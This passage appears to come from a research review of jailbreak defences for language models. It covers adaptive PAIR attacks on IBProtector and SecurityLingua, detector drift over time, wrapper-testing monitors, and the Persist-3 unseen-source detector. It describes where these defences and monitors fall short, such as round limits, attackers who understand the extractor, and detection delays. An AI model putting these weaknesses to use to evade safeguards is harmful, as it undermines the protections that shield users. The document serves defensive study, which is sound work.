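The fixed and adaptive tests are not fully comparable, because undefended Llama-2 has a lower attack success rate in the adaptive test. Even so, a low success rate for fixed prompts is poor evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who can keep trying. On Vicuna, Semantic Smoothing had hardly any effect against the adaptive attack.

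IBProtector did much better than the other defenses on Vicuna, although the attack still succeeded on 26 of 50 requests. On Llama-2, IBProtector reduced successes from 26 to 18. With samples this small, a difference of eight could easily be chance.

The defence also slowed the attack, raising the average number of rounds on Vicuna from 6.1 to 15.6. But a limit of 20 rounds is low for an automated program. If each further 20 rounds succeeded on the same share of the remaining requests, the success rate on Vicuna would reach 89% after 60 rounds, close to the undefended rate. The true figure could be lower if the remaining requests are harder to jailbreak.

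PAIR was also one of the two attacks in IBProtector's training data, and Liu and colleagues tried no other adaptive method. They say adaptive attacks exploit the weak points of each defence, but PAIR is a general-purpose attack, and they did not tailor it to the masks. An attacker who understood the extractor might do better. Li and colleagues report no adaptive test of SecurityLingua, so its 1% average attack success rate can be compared only with IBProtector's results on fixed prompts.

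### Noticing that the prompts have changed

A developer can also accept that the distribution will change and try to keep up with it. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dating from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, even though the jailbreaks were not adapted to the detector. The word classifiers in IBProtector and SecurityLingua also learn from a fixed set of prompts, so they could become outdated in the same way.

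Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless prompts. This works while jailbreaks change gradually, but if the detector labels a completely new kind harmless, it will then be trained on that wrong label.

Piet and colleagues therefore added a monitor that separates a suspected wrapper from its request, combines the wrapper with other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a model complies. This tests what the wrapper does, whether or not it resembles earlier ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks overall and the retrained detector missed 0.2%, but the monitor caught some new ones that the detector had missed.

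*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a stream of attack prompts still comes from a known attack. Its program, Persist-3, compares the model's internal activations for each prompt with those for every known attack. For each attack it calculates a p-value, p, which is roughly the share of that attack's earlier prompts that were at least as unusual. It then averages −ln p over the latest ten prompts and keeps the lowest average among the known attacks. Prompts from a known attack average about 1, while prompts more unusual than 99% of the earlier ones average at least 4.6. Persist-3 raises an alarm when the lowest average stays above a threshold for three steps in a row.

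Persist-3 detected 45.8% of unseen sources, and a version that uses the whole history detected 64.8%. Adding either version to an existing jailbreak detector raised the share of successful attacks flagged before the model's reply reached the user by 7 to 10 percentage points. This helps, but Persist-3 needs 12 prompts from a new source before earlier prompts stop affecting its decision, so it offers little protection against an attacker who needs only one reply.

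### Current frontier models

No one appears to have published a test of a prompt compressor on a current frontier model. The newest model Liu and colleagues tested was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and the newest Li and colleagues tested was one from January 2024. The closest test is of SRD-GUARD, which rewrites prompts and scores the rewrites for risk. It was tested on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much newer model but not a flagship.

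Jailbreaks are still a problem for the strongest models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) evaluated seven flagship models in June and July 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in some of them. Their jailbroken answers may also be more useful to attackers, since *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks reduce answer quality less in stronger models.

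It is hard to predict whether compressors would help these models more or less than the older ones. Liu and colleagues expect a better-aligned model to recognise the harmful words that IBProtector keeps more easily, making the compressor more effective. But a stronger model can also extract more from the full prompt, so it may already find the request inside the wrapper and gain little from a summary that states it.
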